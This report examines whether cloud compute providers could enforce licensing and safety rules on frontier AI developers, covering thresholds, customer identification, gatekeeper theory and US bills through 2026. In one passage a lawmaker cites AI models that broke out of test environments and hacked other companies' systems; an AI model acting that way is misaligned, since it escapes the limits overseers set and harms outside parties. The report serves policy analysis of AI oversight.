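# Compute providers as enforcers of licensing and safety rules for AI developers

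## What are compute providers, and why would a regulator act through them?

A compute provider is a company that supplies large-scale computing power for AI work, either to outside customers or to its own AI teams. Examples include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, rent nearly all their computing power from such providers. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed using that dependence to enforce the law. Under these proposals, a provider would refuse service to a developer that lacks a government licence, or cut off a developer that breaks its safety duties.

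The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Smaller AI projects and nearly all other uses of rented computers fall outside the proposals.

### Training runs and the clusters behind them

A frontier model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, of which there are hundreds of billions or more. The weights are enough to run the model. They start out random, and the model learns them from data in a continuous computing job called a training run. The computers take a batch of text, use the current weights to predict each next word, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. Because chips fail during the run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and the other data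 needed to resume training. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough chips can continue training from that point, even if a government has stopped the original run.

Training the largest AI models takes an enormous amount of computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Newer models may have used more. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. The actual times would be longer, because chips run well below their rated peak.

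The chips also have to be on one fast network. Each chip works on part of the batch or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next adjustment, so one slow link delays all the others. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of providers as regulatory intermediaries, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) described clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips and wrote that the technology of the time required those chips to be in one place. Sites have since grown, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had about 700,000 of its own AI chips on a single Indiana campus at the end of 2025, mostly or wholly for Anthropic's use.

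A developer that rents such a cluster controls its own code and data, but the provider controls the building, the power, the network and the software that decides which account may use which chips. The provider can therefore restrict or end the developer's access at any time, without the developer's help. A company that sells chips outright has no such power after delivery. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, base much of their case on this difference between rented access and exported chips, which nobody can call back.

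Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI arm use hardware owned by their parent companies, though SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Adding up Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the computing power that the five used. Heim and colleagues want in-house supply to count as provision too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by labelling its use internal. That closes a loophole on paper, but it also makes Google and Meta responsible for enforcing the rules on their own AI developers.

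### What a provider might have to check

Most proposals apply rules only above a compute threshold, an amount of computation such as 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a simple but imprecise way to identify potentially dangerous models, with computation used as a proxy for capability. The imprecision is acceptable because computation can be known earlier than capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, whereas a developer has to plan the size of a run before it starts. Providers can also count computation without inspecting customers' work, because they bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours convert into operations.

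Any such rule depends on customer identification, which means establishing who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Egan and Heim borrowed the idea from banks, which call it know-your-customer, or KYC. When they wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI computing power. Without such checks, a developer that a provider had turned away could return as a subsidiary with a new name.

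Governments could then attach quite different requirements to a known customer.

- A developer licence is government permission for a company to develop frontier models at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches a regime of this sort, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems.
- A training permit covers one particular training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in controls, gives the example of a time-limited licence for a very large run, which an authority would grant once the developer had passed an audit.
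- Registration is a duty to notify the government, which need not approve anything. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue, for instance, that it can offer a model to the public because expert testers with full access failed to get usable help with making a pathogen.

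A provider could check a licence against an official list, a permit against its dates and the size of the run, and a registration against a receipt. It could also confirm that a safety case exists, but judging whether the argument in it holds requires people who know the model and the science, and a provider normally has neither the staff nor the access to do that. The competence gap is the difference between what a rule requires a provider to check and what the provider has the knowledge and access to judge.

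### The four roles

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's possible duties into four roles. As a securer, it protects model weights, training data and the customer's algorithms from theft, using guards and locks as well as firewalls. As a record keeper, it retains information on who used how much computing power, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it actively checks the customer's identity, whether a job is really training, and whether the amount of computation matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access.

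The four are not equally practical. The same authors judge that providers can already keep records easily, and can probably recognise large training jobs and estimate their size from data they hold. They cannot confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Cutting off an account is routine, since providers already do it to customers who break their terms of service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates it as deployable now.

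Providers can enforce rules before or during a training run. Before a run, the provider would perform an admission check, confirming that the customer has the required permission before granting access to a large cluster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly suggests that providers could refuse their services to unlicensed firms. During a run, the provider might receive a halt order, a binding government instruction to stop or slow a training run or a deployed model. Heim and colleagues also list milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips a customer may use during an investigation.

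They insist that enforcement stay separate from verification. Suppose an employee tells the regulator that a developer is training a model on an expired permit. The regulator investigates, confirms the report and sends the provider a halt order, and the provider suspends the account. The provider needs to know only that the order is genuine and which account it concerns. It does not have to inspect code, classify jobs or judge whether the model is dangerous. A provider that notices something odd can also report it to the regulator without cutting off the customer's access.

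A scheme can give a provider the power to cut off a developer's compute without making the provider responsible for detecting violations. Critics who show that providers are bad at detecting violations have shown that someone else must do it, but not that providers would be bad at enforcement.

### Kraakman's conditions

The legal theory of this arrangement predates large AI models. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. The classic case is an accountant who did not commit a company's fraud but can disrupt it by refusing to sign off the books, because the fraud depends on that signature. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain 2006) quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel such help, and each can be translated fairly directly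 to compute.

1. There must be "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". Fining the developer afterwards is the ordinary remedy, and for most harms it may do. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them later. If frontier training carries no risk on that scale, the case for conscripting providers is weak from the start.
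2. There must be "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". A provider earns money by renting out chips and loses it by switching them off. It has its own reasons to expel a customer who does not pay or who attacks its network, but few to expel a paying one who skipped a safety test.
3. The law needs "gatekeepers who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the "preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". One refusal achieves little if the next provider says yes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names the two obvious exits: a provider in a laxer country, and chips of one's own.
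4. The law also needs "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". Counting chip-hours is cheap. Auditing a customer's safety work would be expensive, and the customer would have to open its most valuable secrets to a company that may be a competitor.

A halt order eases the fourth condition, since the regulator pays for the detecting, but leaves the third as demanding as before.

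Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper with policing duties becomes more suspicious of everyone it deals with. For compute, this burden seems modest if the duties apply only to the handful of customers who rent frontier-scale clusters. It would grow quickly if a low threshold brought in universities and start-ups.

His distinction between bouncers and chaperones, which Zittrain applies to the internet, is perhaps more useful here than the list. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a missing ticket. A chaperone works closely with a client, understands the client's business and influences the client's behaviour. Zittrain shows that one duty can take either form. A website that must judge for itself whether its users' posts are defamatory is acting as a chaperone, while one that removes posts after a complaint is closer to a bouncer.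 A compute provider acts as a bouncer when it checks a licence before granting access or obeys a halt order. If it has to decide whether a safety case is adequate, it becomes a chaperone, but it lacks the long professional training in the client's affairs that makes the role possible for a lawyer or an accountant.

### Why compute seems to fit

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give four reasons why governments can regulate AI more easily through computing power than through its other ingredients. Compute is detectable because large amounts of it use too much electricity to hide easily. OpenAI reported using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Compute is excludable because a chip that one company is using is not available to another, and whoever holds it can deny it to others. Ideas, data and model weights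 can be copied and used by many people at once. Even a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on one disk. Compute is also quantifiable, in chips and operations. Finally, a small number of firms supply it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator would also need to include CoreWeave and SpaceX, which rent to frontier developers too, but the list would still be short.

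The fit has limits, which the same authors acknowledge. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for any given capability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models that have it over time. Some specialised models also need relatively little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. They argue that as long as more computation produces more capability, the most capable models at any time will come from a few developers with very large clusters. This supports enforcement through providers for the most capable models, but not for most others. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a stronger objection, that capable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) make control through cloud companies partly obsolete, since people can run them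 almost anywhere. This objection seems right about the use of finished models, but it is weaker for training, which still needs a large cluster.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also warn that governments and companies can abuse control over compute, and they want that control subject to judicial review and other safeguards.

All four properties describe hardware, so they help a regulator find the machines, measure them and take them away. They don't show whether a model was developed carefully, because a cluster running a well-tested model draws the same power and is billed for the same chip-hours as one running a recklessly built model. The case for provider enforcement therefore depends on three questions that can't be answered from facts about the hardware.

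To enforce a rule, a compute provider must be able to detect a violation, judge it, and be willing to act on it. A provider can identify an unlicensed customer if it knows who the customer is, and it can see an unusually large job in its usage data, but it cannot tell from outside whether a developer skipped a safety test. Whether it can judge a violation depends on whether the law asks for a yes-or-no check of a document or for an opinion on the science. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, observes that intermediaries such as accountants and bankers exist mainly to sell services and are reluctant to police their clients. A compute provider has more reason than most to be reluctant, because the customer it must cut off may be among its largest, and in some cases, as with Amazon and Anthropic, the provider owns part of that customer.

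## Which laws and bills tie access to compute to a licence?

No federal law in the United States requires a company to hold a licence before it develops a frontier model, so American compute providers have no licence to check. However, sanctions law forbids them to do business with the people and companies on the Treasury Department's lists. A provider complies by checking customers' names against the lists, which is roughly how it would enforce a developer licence. The lists are not based on how carefully a customer trains its models.

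The current administration has disclaimed any plan to license AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that officials have since contradicted that clause. It says the steps the administration has taken since April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise treats approval before release as the administration's existing approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That demand falls on the developers, whom officials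 can contact directly because they are few and well known, with little need to go through the firms that rent them chips.

### The lapsed rules on foreign customers

Executive Order 14110, the revoked Biden order, gave compute providers a larger role than any rule now in force. Besides the 10^26-operation reporting duty for developers, it required anyone who owned or acquired a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100 chips at their rated low-precision peak, and a cluster running at that rate would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

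The order also required the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies with foreign customers, and Commerce published a proposal in January 2024. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its beneficial (ultimate) owners, and to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let Commerce ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or from particular countries, in response to malicious cyber activity.

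Heim and colleagues examined these powers in 2024 and found that they did not let the government make a provider stop a foreign customer's frontier training. The provider would have had to identify the customer and report the run, but could have kept supplying the chips. The power to ban accounts came closest to a duty to refuse service, but Commerce designed it for hackers who rent American servers, and it does not clearly cover a foreign laboratory that openly trains a dangerous model. The customer checks did not apply to American developers.

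Neither measure binds anyone today. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce had issued no final rule by then, and a proposed rule creates no duties. Part of the legal basis for customer identification survives because it rests on an order that Trump signed in January 2021. A later administration could probably use the 2021 order to revive the identity checks. Reviving the duty to report training runs would require a new order or a statute.

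### Proposals that give the provider a task

Some of the most ambitious licensing texts came from outside government. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a draft statute that a Washington advocacy group offered to congressional offices to use in whole or in part. It combined permits, hardware monitoring, liability rules and emergency powers. The group's announcement, Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a new federal agency, a classification of AI systems by risk, and both civil and criminal liability for violations. Hardware monitoring matters to a permit system because an agency that knows where the large clusters are can look there for developers that didn't apply.

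A year later the same group published a narrower text, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications. The permit would cover deployment. Independent auditors would first certify the developer's safeguards. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit. AI data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer identification.

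A provider could do little to enforce that permit at the training stage, because the developer applies for it after training and would have no permit to show when renting a cluster. The spending threshold is also hard for a provider to check, since it knows what it has billed a customer but not what the customer has spent on data, staff or another company's chips. According to the announcement, the customer checks are meant to prevent unauthorised access. That makes the provider what Heim and colleagues call a securer, and leaves enforcement to the government.

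California came closest to enacting a provider duty. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its main safety rules would have applied to developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A separate section applied to anyone operating a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the cluster, and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to repeat the check for each further job of that size, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.

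Unusually, the same section required the operator to be able to shut down promptly all the resources that a customer was using to train or run models. But the bill did not specify any occasion on which the operator had to do so, and it did not create a licence for developers. Developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, and the attorney general could sue those that did not. If a court wanted to stop a run, the provider would have been able to shut it down, but it had no duty to refuse customers on its own account.

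The most detailed federal text covering both developers and compute providers is S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it in the Senate on December 19, 2024, with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in one of those fields.

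Under Section 8, owners of data centres that can perform 10^20 operations per second must report each site's location and the owner's name. Cloud providers and chip sellers must follow the office's customer-identification standards and report that they are doing so. Developers must follow standards for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave) and for protecting their model weights. Anyone who wants to deploy a covered model must run an evaluation designed by the government and submit the results with a written notice. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days, and may prohibit deployment if it finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks.

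The identification standards cover only transactions with foreign persons. The provider must collect the customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners. It must also report potential customers who might endanger national security, but need not turn them away. The bill counts any entity organised under American law as a United States person, so the checks would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. It seems they would not have applied to a foreign company that rented its cluster through a Delaware subsidiary either.

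The bill does not require advance approval even for release. Section 9 forbids anyone to deploy a model that the office has prohibited, but neither section 8 nor section 9 requires a developer to wait until a review is over. Commerce could have added that requirement, since the bill let it set timelines by regulation. The bill is less clear about training. Its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, but it covers a model only if American users can access it, and nobody outside the company can access a model that is still in training. In any case, the office can prohibit only deployment.

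A person who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and the office could have fined anyone subject to the act up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. A cloud company would have risked those fines by ignoring the identification standards, but probably not by continuing to host a prohibited model, because the bill defines deployment as something a developer does. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after Romney introduced it.

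### Bills that leave the provider out

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in a short statement of principles without statutory text. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework set no compute threshold and gave compute providers no role in enforcement.

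Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 does less on licensing but has tougher penalties. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a system unless they did. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, and considers that large enough to stop companies from treating fines as a business expense. The department would later use the test data to help design standards and licensing procedures. This order makes some sense, because a licensing body needs criteria and the programme would produce evidence for them, but in the meantime developers could train any system on any cluster they could rent.

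By June 2026 the main activity had moved to the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its federal model-testing programme was voluntary, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the draft's framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

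The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) prohibits a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every year. This is only a registration requirement, although the drafters wrote it as a prohibition. Commerce publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so a provider could check in a minute whether a customer is on it.

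The act's registration clause does not require compute providers to enforce it. The act's 22 definitions cover developers, auditors and model weights, but not cloud companies, data centres or other suppliers of compute. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company qualifies as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so a full year of penalties would cost a company at that threshold about 1 per cent of its average annual spending. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, and a general penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to violations of the same section. The wording does not make clear how the two penalties fit together.

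The timing would also make it hard for a willing provider to help. A company counts as a frontier developer only once it has trained a frontier model or begun to, and it has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as a large one. A first training run on 100,000 H100s could well be over by then. A new company with billions in investment and almost no sales would not have to file at all, since a large developer must also have had revenue above $50 million in the same three years. Commerce may raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but the text gives it no power to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

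The FRONTIER Act moved slowly. In late August one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee session in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan then reworked the FRONTIER Act, and her office released a section-by-section summary on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress in December 2026. They say it sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte had not formally joined it.

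Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations, rather than government testers, would evaluate the models. Because the licence applies at release, a company could rent a cluster and complete a training run without one.

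The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and a discussion draft was available by early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

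Compute is the most measurable of those inputs, so this clause may come closer than anything else in the three bills to a power to ration training. CAISI might, for example, make a developer commit to a maximum number of operations for its next model. The developer would still be responsible for keeping within the limit, although the provider has the billing records that would show a breach. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Its emergency powers, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act and in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, differ from licensing because they let officials stop a particular model but do not require anyone to get permission first.

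### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What needs permission | Trigger | What the compute provider must do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | The developer | Sophisticated general-purpose models; some high-risk uses | Nothing | Remained a framework |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Nothing; developers report runs | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report large clusters | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
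| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Nothing | Foreign cloud customers; large models useful for cyberattacks | Identify foreign customers and report their large runs; obey any account bans | No final rule before the 2025 revocation |
| Center for AI Policy model act, 2024 | AI systems, under a permit scheme | Level of risk | Hardware monitoring and reporting, with details left to the full text | Remained a model text |
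| California SB 1047, 2024 | Nothing; developers follow a safety protocol | 10^26 operations and $100 million; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Identify customers, keep records, be able to shut down their resources | Newsom vetoed it |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Nothing in advance, but the government may block release | 10^26 operations; data centres of 10^20 operations per second | Identify foreign customers; report large data centres and risky customers | Died when the Congress ended |
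| Center for AI Policy model act, 2025 | Release | $1 billion spent on training | Secure data centres and identify customers | Remained a model text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release, through compulsory testing | 10^26 operations | Nothing | Not law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Nothing; federal testing is voluntary | Frontier model development | No duty reported | Became the basis for the FRONTIER Act |
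| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Nothing; large developers register | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests | Nothing in the registration clause | Trahan released a revised outline in November |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Release | Advanced AI models | No duty reported | Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Release and internal use, through federal testing and standards | Frontier models | No duty reported | Discussion draft |

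Six of the twelve proposals give compute providers duties, mostly identifying customers, reporting clusters or keeping buildings secure. Judging by the texts and by sponsors' or reporters' summaries, none requires a provider to refuse a developer for lacking a licence or permit. The account bans in the Commerce proposal would have required refusals for a different reason. SB 1047 required providers to have the means to cut a developer off, but did not require them to use it.

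All six proposals that involve providers date from between October 2023 and April 2025. Later bills focus on the developer, although the FRONTIER Act's public register would make an admission check easier than ever. Perhaps their drafters saw no need for an intermediary when a few large companies do nearly all frontier training and the government can fine them directly. Direct fines are a sensible approach to a developer with a head office, staff and billions of dollars in revenue. They are less effective against a company that is willing to ignore them or has no assets in the country, which are the cases where Kraakman thought gatekeepers worth the trouble.

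A short clause could add the missing duty to one of these bills by forbidding anyone to supply a cluster above a stated size to a developer that is not on the register. It is harder to decide when a developer should need permission. Sponsors have mostly chosen release, for the good reason that evaluators can test a finished model but can only guess about a planned one. By then, however, the weights exist and the provider has already supplied the large, concentrated cluster that made provider enforcement attractive, though it can still refuse to host the model for the public.

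### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that companies' own incentives are too weak to keep the public safe. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said existing law lets a company deploy any model, however dangerous it is to the public. A licence requires the company to produce evidence of safety before it deploys a model, whereas an ordinary liability rule addresses damage afterwards. Maloy, the Republican on the SAFE AI Act, said companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

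Developers have also supported licensing. In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Opponents of licensing took such support as a warning, because a company that already has lawyers and a safety team can afford an application process more easily than its next competitor can. The worry is reasonable, and drafters have tried to address it. S. 5616 declares that new requirements should not bar new entrants, and the $1 billion floor in the 2025 model act would exempt nearly every start-up. A high floor protects small companies but does less for a challenger about to cross it, which is the competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear.

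Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more basic objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Because the cost of building a model with a given capability keeps falling, they doubted that licences could keep capable models out of the wrong hands for long, and they expected the attempt to concentrate power in a few companies. Their argument is hard to answer if the aim is to keep a capability scarce permanently. Sponsors can fairly reply that they only want the first company to reach a dangerous capability to have tested for it, which a licence could achieve even if a hundred others catch up within two years. The value of the delay before others catch up depends on whether governments and companies use it to prepare.

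Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost. In his veto message, he argued that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that rules covering only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. These objections apply to every proposal here with a 10^26 threshold. They show that compute-based licensing is incomplete, but not that the largest models should go unlicensed.

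A licensing office's standard for approval is also hard to set. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private auditors would judge a model's risk acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. There is no agreed way to quantify either. An office with a standard this loose could approve everything, stall an application for months or show favouritism, and an applicant would struggle to prove any of these. S. 5616 gave reviewers a narrower task, with five named categories of risk, published deadlines, a written explanation for each refusal and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

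If the Center for American Progress is right that an informal licensing regime already exists, developers have to seek approval even without a licensing statute, and the officials who decide have no statutory criteria to follow. Some people who dislike licensing might therefore prefer a narrow statute to the current practice.

Other critics have called the federal bills too weak or objected to provisions bundled with them. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock (2026), in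 *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state law. A Senate draft in September, covered by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The three bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

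California and New York require large AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither state's law requires them to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has broadly similar requirements. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, but SB 53 omits SB 1047's duties for cluster operators, including the duty to be able to shut a customer down.

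## How would a provider refuse an unlicensed developer?

No published proposal describes the whole process by which a provider would check a developer before granting access. Egan and Heim describe in detail how a provider would identify its customers. Heim and colleagues describe what a provider could require before granting access, and how it could respond if a customer didn't meet those requirements. Neither paper designs a government register of licences or explains how a provider would consult one. The steps marked below as reconstruction are inferences that fill those gaps.

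Suppose a start-up wants to rent 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train its first frontier model, and the law requires both a developer licence and a training permit.

### From the order to the decision

The provider starts by checking the order, before the customer can use any chips. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) observed that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, and that providers often built large clusters for one customer. The sales team therefore knows the size and length of the rental in advance and can work out whether it would allow a run above the compute threshold.

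Some customers reach the threshold gradually, by adding to a smaller contract. For them, Egan and Heim want the provider to keep a running total of chip-hours, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few such cases, because nearly all customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

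Next, the provider identifies the company. Egan and Heim adapt a banking checklist that covers the company's name, legal form, registered address and tax number, with proof of incorporation and a list of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider would also collect a full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. It would then check the answers against government registries. If the source of the company's money was unclear, the company might have to explain it or lose access. The start-up should already have most of this information, since its bank will have asked for it. For customers who seem to be hiding something, Heim and colleagues point to the banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

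The customer also declares what it wants the chips for, though Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use its declaration to show that it was training several small models rather than one large model that needed permission. Such statements are hard to verify, as Egan and Heim concede, because providers promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services that make looking impossible. Catching a false declaration would therefore depend mostly on monitoring after access begins.

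In a permit scheme, the declaration would presumably also determine which document the provider asked for. A customer training above the threshold would need a permit, while one that only wanted to run a finished model might need just a licence. The law could also make a false declaration an offence, so a developer that deceived its provider would still be liable.

The provider then checks whether the developer has permission. Heim and colleagues propose that the law could bar providers from supplying compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. They don't specify what form the proof would take. Checking an official register, which is again a reconstruction rather than their proposal, seems safer than accepting a certificate from the developer, because the certificate could be forged or the licence since revoked.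 Heim and colleagues worry that AI tools that already produce convincing fake identity cards could also produce fake business papers.

The provider would look up the company in the register by its tax number, since names can be ambiguous. The register would show the status of the licence, the dates of the permit and the number of operations the permit allowed. The provider would not see or judge the safety case behind the permit. If the licence was valid but the order implied a larger run than the permit covered, the provider would refer the question to the regulator.

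If everything matches, the provider grants access up to the permitted amount. Heim and colleagues suggest pausing a run whose computation exceeds what the developer's approvals allow. In this report's reconstruction, the provider could do this by converting the permit into a number of chips and an end date, and limiting the account to both. But Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, because developers refine the model through repeated trials. A developer with a permit for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations might therefore need to rent enough compute for 4 to 8 × 10^26. Capping the rental at the permit's figure would stop an honest developer partway, while allowing four times that figure would let a dishonest developer do a training run four times as large as the permit allowed. The permit could set separate limits for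 the run and the whole rental, but a provider that only counts chip-hours could enforce only the rental limit.

Finally, the provider repeats the check when circumstances change. Egan and Heim propose doing this when a new contract takes a customer over the threshold, or when the customer buys more than its stated project needs. A licensing scheme would add other occasions, which are reconstructions: a change of owner, a revoked licence, or the end date of the permit. Because chips fail and runs take longer than planned, a provider that cut the start-up off at midnight on day 90 might stop a run the regulator had no objection to. A warning several weeks ahead would help, as would a short automatic extension for developers that had applied to renew.

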